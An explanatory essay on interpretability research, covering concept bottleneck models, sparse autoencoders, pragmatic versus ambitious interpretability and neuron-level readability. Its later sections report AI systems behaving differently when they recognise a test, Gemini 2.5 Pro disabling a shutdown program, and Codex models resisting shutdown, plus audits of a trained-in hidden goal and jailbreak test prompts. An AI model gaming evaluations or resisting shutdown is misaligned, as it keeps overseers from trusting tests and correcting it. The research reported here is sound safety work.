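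score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose the concept "football" adds 2.7 to the score for "goal", the unnamed concepts add 0.5 and the remainder adds 0.1, for a total of 3.3. Switching off "football" at this step lowers the score by exactly 2.7. This makes it easy to see how much a concept contributed, and to strengthen or suppress it. The sum doesn't show how the earlier layers identified the text as being about football.

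Guide Labs got the concept names by having a language model tag millions of passages, then grouping the tags into about 33,700 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training text, roughly 1.5 trillion tokens.

The concept layer seems to reduce performance much less than sparse weights do. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold, and found that it reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

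### Does a concept mean what its label suggests?

The sum is exact whatever the concepts mean. A concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. The model's designers could then correctly calculate the effect of switching off "sports" without realising that this also removed information about gender.

Guide Labs used several measures to reduce this leakage. The training error includes a term for disagreement with the labels. Early in training, the model uses the labels themselves in place of its own estimates, which leaves less room for other information to enter those estimates. Another penalty reduces duplication between the unnamed and named concepts, and randomly dropping parts of the remainder during training keeps the model from relying on it too much. These measures make leakage less likely, but none guarantees that a concept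 contains only what its label describes.

Madsen and colleagues also tested the labels by showing annotators the words most characteristic of the passages with a given label and asking them to rate, from 1 to 5, how well various names fit those words. Guide Labs' names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of similar but incorrect concepts 2.72 or less.

This is good evidence that the labels suit the passages, although the ratings covered only 34 concepts. The words came from the labelled text, not the model's activations, so this is not direct evidence about Steerling-8B. To test the model itself, the researchers had a language model judge whether the tokens that a concept promotes match its name. That check could reveal a badly wrong label, but it could easily miss a little information about gender in the "sports" concept.

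The unnamed concepts start without labels, so someone has to interpret them after training, as with the features of an SAE. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs reports finding unnamed concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages.

### The same concepts, used differently

Madsen and colleagues argue that a fixed list of concepts makes explanations comparable between training runs. If they trained Steerling-8B again, "sports" would have the same place in the list, so nobody would have to search for its counterpart in the new model. This is an advantage over attention heads and SAE features, but it applies only to the named concepts. There appears to be no published test of whether a retrained Steerling-8B would give the named concepts the same meanings or rely on them as much as the original does.

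In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether image classifiers trained from different seeds rely on the same concepts. They trained ten concept bottleneck models on each of five datasets, kept those whose accuracy was close to the best, and listed the ten concepts that mattered most to each model's predictions. If all the models relied on the same concepts, the combined list for a dataset would have ten entries. On four datasets it had between 36 and 51. The fifth dataset offered only six concepts, so it could not show a difference.

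The models agreed better on which concepts were present. For two pairs of easily confused animals, the average cosine similarity between different models' concept estimates was 0.80 and 0.85. So two models may both recognise a bird's beak and wing pattern, while one identifies the species mainly by the beak and the other by the wing pattern. Some of the difference may arise because certain concepts usually occur together, so a model can rely on either.

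Feng and colleagues then trained models with a reward for learning different concepts from one another. The combined lists of concepts grew to between 57 and 63 entries on the same four datasets, with little or no loss of accuracy. Many readable explanations therefore worked about equally well, and naming the concepts did not determine which one a model would learn.

### Designing for recurrence

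Making a mechanism recur requires a different kind of constraint, one that favours the same solution in every run. Weight decay does this to some extent. Bali and colleagues found that it made attention heads more stable across seeds, but it does not reveal what a head does. Pooling several SAEs gives a more stable dictionary but does not make the model itself more reproducible.

A developer could combine the two kinds of constraint by reversing Feng and colleagues' reward, penalising a new concept bottleneck model for relying on different concepts from an earlier one. The new model might also repeat the earlier one's mistakes, so someone would first have to check that the concepts the earlier model relied on were good grounds for its predictions.

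For sparse transformers, the first step is to measure how much their circuits vary. Researchers could train the same small model from ten seeds and run the circuit search many times on each. If circuits from different models differed no more than circuits from repeated searches of one model, there would be no evidence that retraining had changed the mechanism. Without the repeated searches, researchers could easily mistake the kind of variation Drori found for a difference between the models.

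## Does a large model have to be understood in full?

Models designed to be readable are still much less capable than the leading ones, so most interpretability researchers study ordinary models. They disagree about how much of such a model they need to understand. Some pursue ambitious interpretability, which means trying to reverse-engineer a network until they have a nearly complete account of how it computes its outputs. Others pursue pragmatic interpretability and try to understand only enough to do a particular job, such as detecting dangerous requests.

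### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had switched from the ambitious goal to pragmatic work, partly because progress had been disappointing. SAEs still failed to reproduce a significant part of a model's activations, and the gap showed no sign of closing. When researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which made the experiment hard to interpret. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so researchers have far more to explain than a single prediction.

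The same models give pragmatic researchers more to work on, because they show worrying behaviour that earlier models did not. The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly corrected for this with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations:

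steering vector = activations on "you're in a test" − activations on "you are talking to a real user"

If the activations were (2, 5) on the first prompt and (2, 1) on the second, the vector would be (0, 4). Subtracting it would turn activations of (3, 6) into (3, 2), which lowers the second number, where the prompts differed, and leaves the first unchanged. With the real vector subtracted, Sonnet misbehaved in about 8% of tests.

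Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that this took one pair of prompts and no deep understanding of the model. SAEs did not work better, despite years of research on them. The vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but says researchers need to check for it.

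The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models in place of goals they can't test yet. Making Sonnet stop recognising tests, for example, stands in for doing the same with more capable future models. But researchers may get better at the proxy without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss every lie that the model plans more carefully.

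### How SAEs did on a practical task

Earlier results with SAEs had led the team to this approach. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some test prompts used unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous text.

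The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to do best on the unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to learn misleading cues, but they found the opposite. The table compares the SAE-based classifiers with a linear probe, which uses all the activations.

| What the classifier used | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations (linear probe) | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
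| One SAE feature | Failed to fit the training prompts | Worse than the probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the probe |
| The SAE's approximation of the activations | 0.002 below the probe | 0.048 below the probe |

The last row suggests that the SAE discarded information that mattered for the task. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap between the SAE features and the probe.

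The SAEs did help the researchers find a fault in their data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes. The researchers corrected this before comparing the classifiers. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE-based classifiers on many datasets and found no consistent advantage over simple methods, which could also find faults in the data. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results much more negative than those they had reported a few months earlier. Two members of the Google DeepMind team co-authored the paper, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

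An experiment with artificial data may help explain the failures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations from known features and trained four types of SAE on them. Three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Google DeepMind's team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and this result suggests that was a poor target.

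Nanda concludes that SAEs are good for discovering something unexpected in a model, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. This seems a fair reading of the evidence so far, though the evidence doesn't rule out better SAEs. Smith and colleagues also point out that "harmful intent" may be too vague a concept for any small set of features to capture.

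### Objections to judging research by tasks

A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would probably have done worse work if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. In an appendix, the team accepts that this might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But it thinks curiosity already attracts too many people to basic research, so the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good by working on a practical problem.

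*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection, that researchers judge interpretability methods by the same scores as ordinary methods, even though interpretability methods need extra work. The methods that stay in use are then the ones that outscore the others, whether or not they helped anyone understand a model.

Google DeepMind argues that a task can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other teams tried to discover it. But such a test is hard to arrange. The teams also received the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so they could rely largely on a good text search to find the goal.

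### The case for reading neurons directly

The strongest recent argument for the ambitious goal comes from Goodfire. Researchers had turned to SAEs because they believed superposition makes single neurons unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that this was mostly a misreading and that researchers can study the neurons directly.

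The best-known example of a confusing neuron came from InceptionV1, an image network that Cammarata helped study. The neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

He also retrained InceptionV1 after making some ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but in the retrained version he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where the larger networks had a neuron for each kind. They did not show the combinations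 of unrelated things that the superposition hypothesis would suggest.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from the way neurons grow during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

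Modern language models also look much more interpretable than older studies suggested. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's strong positive and negative responses separately. He estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak responses he includes and on what counts as one job, so he warns against taking them too precisely.

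### Tests on a current model

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire followed this essay with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its MLPs into many blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks to zero each time the model ran, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strongest 7.8% of activations. But different neurons are strongly active on different texts, so this doesn't mean that researchers can ignore 92.2% of the neurons. A 2.9% increase in loss can also be a much larger share of the loss that a better model could remove. If a model's loss is 2.8, and a larger model could remove at most 0.8 of that, the increase of about 0.08 is a tenth of the removable part. The average increase can also be small even when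 a rare behaviour is seriously damaged.

AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** The researchers removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
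- **Synthesis:** A language model used the description to write new text. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Synthesis is the most convincing of the three, because a description that merely fitted the examples would be unlikely to produce a stronger response than any of them. Simulation is also demanding, since it requires predicting how strongly the neuron responds to each token. Both tests work best for strong activations, and the descriptions are less precise for weak ones. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes.

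Some support comes from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and had traced circuits directly through the neurons. Independent work matters because Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying the company or partnering with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

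### What the critics dispute

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to Newsroom America. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the outlook for interpretability in a major way. He also objected that it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

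Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the claims are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The concession in this reply is large, because most of the difficulty may lie in how neurons work in combination. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% probably measure different things, so they need not conflict. Someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. Small errors also compound. Suppose an answer depends on 20 neurons, and the description of each has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 descriptions are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

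testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the results also depend on which texts the researchers used. The main reason for studying a model's internals is to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so the descriptions should be tested on jailbreaks, nonsense, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A useful explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. This is a fair standard, and success with ordinary text doesn't meet it.

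### Studying patterns instead of parts

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a full explanation is possible, because a terabyte-sized model may be impossible to summarise briefly enough for people to grasp. At 16 bits each, a terabyte holds 500 billion weights, and reading one per second would take almost 16,000 years. People can't describe in detail how they make their own decisions, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers have merely assumed that a model's reasoning follows steps a person could understand. They would rather study higher-level patterns in a model's representations and behaviour.

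An explanation can be much shorter than the thing it explains, so a model's size alone doesn't determine whether it has to be understood in full. A description such as "this head attends to the preceding token" summarises a great many weights. It is harder to tell whether such summaries leave out something important. Google DeepMind's team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded mostly with the clear structure. If a dangerous behaviour depended on the messy part, a summary could miss it even if it was right about almost everything else.

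The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues treats ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as two of six approaches, each with its own trade-offs. They say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures that ordinary testing misses. One risk they list is false confidence based on a partial or incorrect explanation. According to the University of Oxford's announcement of the survey, understanding a model does not by itself make it safe, although interpretability could help people find hidden behaviours and correct what a model has learned. On this view, the methods are ready to supplement other safety checks but not to replace them.

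### What each strategy offers reproducibility

The pragmatic tools are easy to reproduce. Anyone with the same model and the same pair of prompts can calculate the same steering vector, apart from rounding, because no step involves training or chance. A linear probe needs training, but it can be as easy to reproduce as any other logistic regression. Other teams don't need a correct account of why a tool works to reproduce it, run it on the same test and compare scores.

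Repeating a score on one model is weak evidence about the next model, though. For example, Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

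This was a good explanation of Gemini's behaviour because it led to a correct prediction. But the research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspect that models trained for programming treat the shutdown program as a puzzle to solve, but they can't look inside the Codex models to check. Without knowing what produces the behaviour in each model, they could not tell in advance which models the clearer instruction would fail on.

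A fuller account could support such predictions. Neurons also have a practical advantage over SAE features as a starting point for that account. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts points out that an SAE's features are not uniquely determined even if it reconstructs the activations perfectly, and SAEs trained from different seeds do find different features. A finished model's weights fix its neurons, so everyone who studies that model starts with the same list.

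That advantage disappears when someone trains the model again, because the neuron that detects "do it yourself" may have a different number or not exist. Even a complete catalogue of Qwen's neurons would describe only Qwen. Cammarata's more general claims could apply to other models. One is that smaller networks have broader categories instead of unrelated mixtures, which other researchers could test by training his improved InceptionV1 from several seeds at each size. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as an unrelated mixture, and have people judge the neurons without knowing which network each neuron came from.
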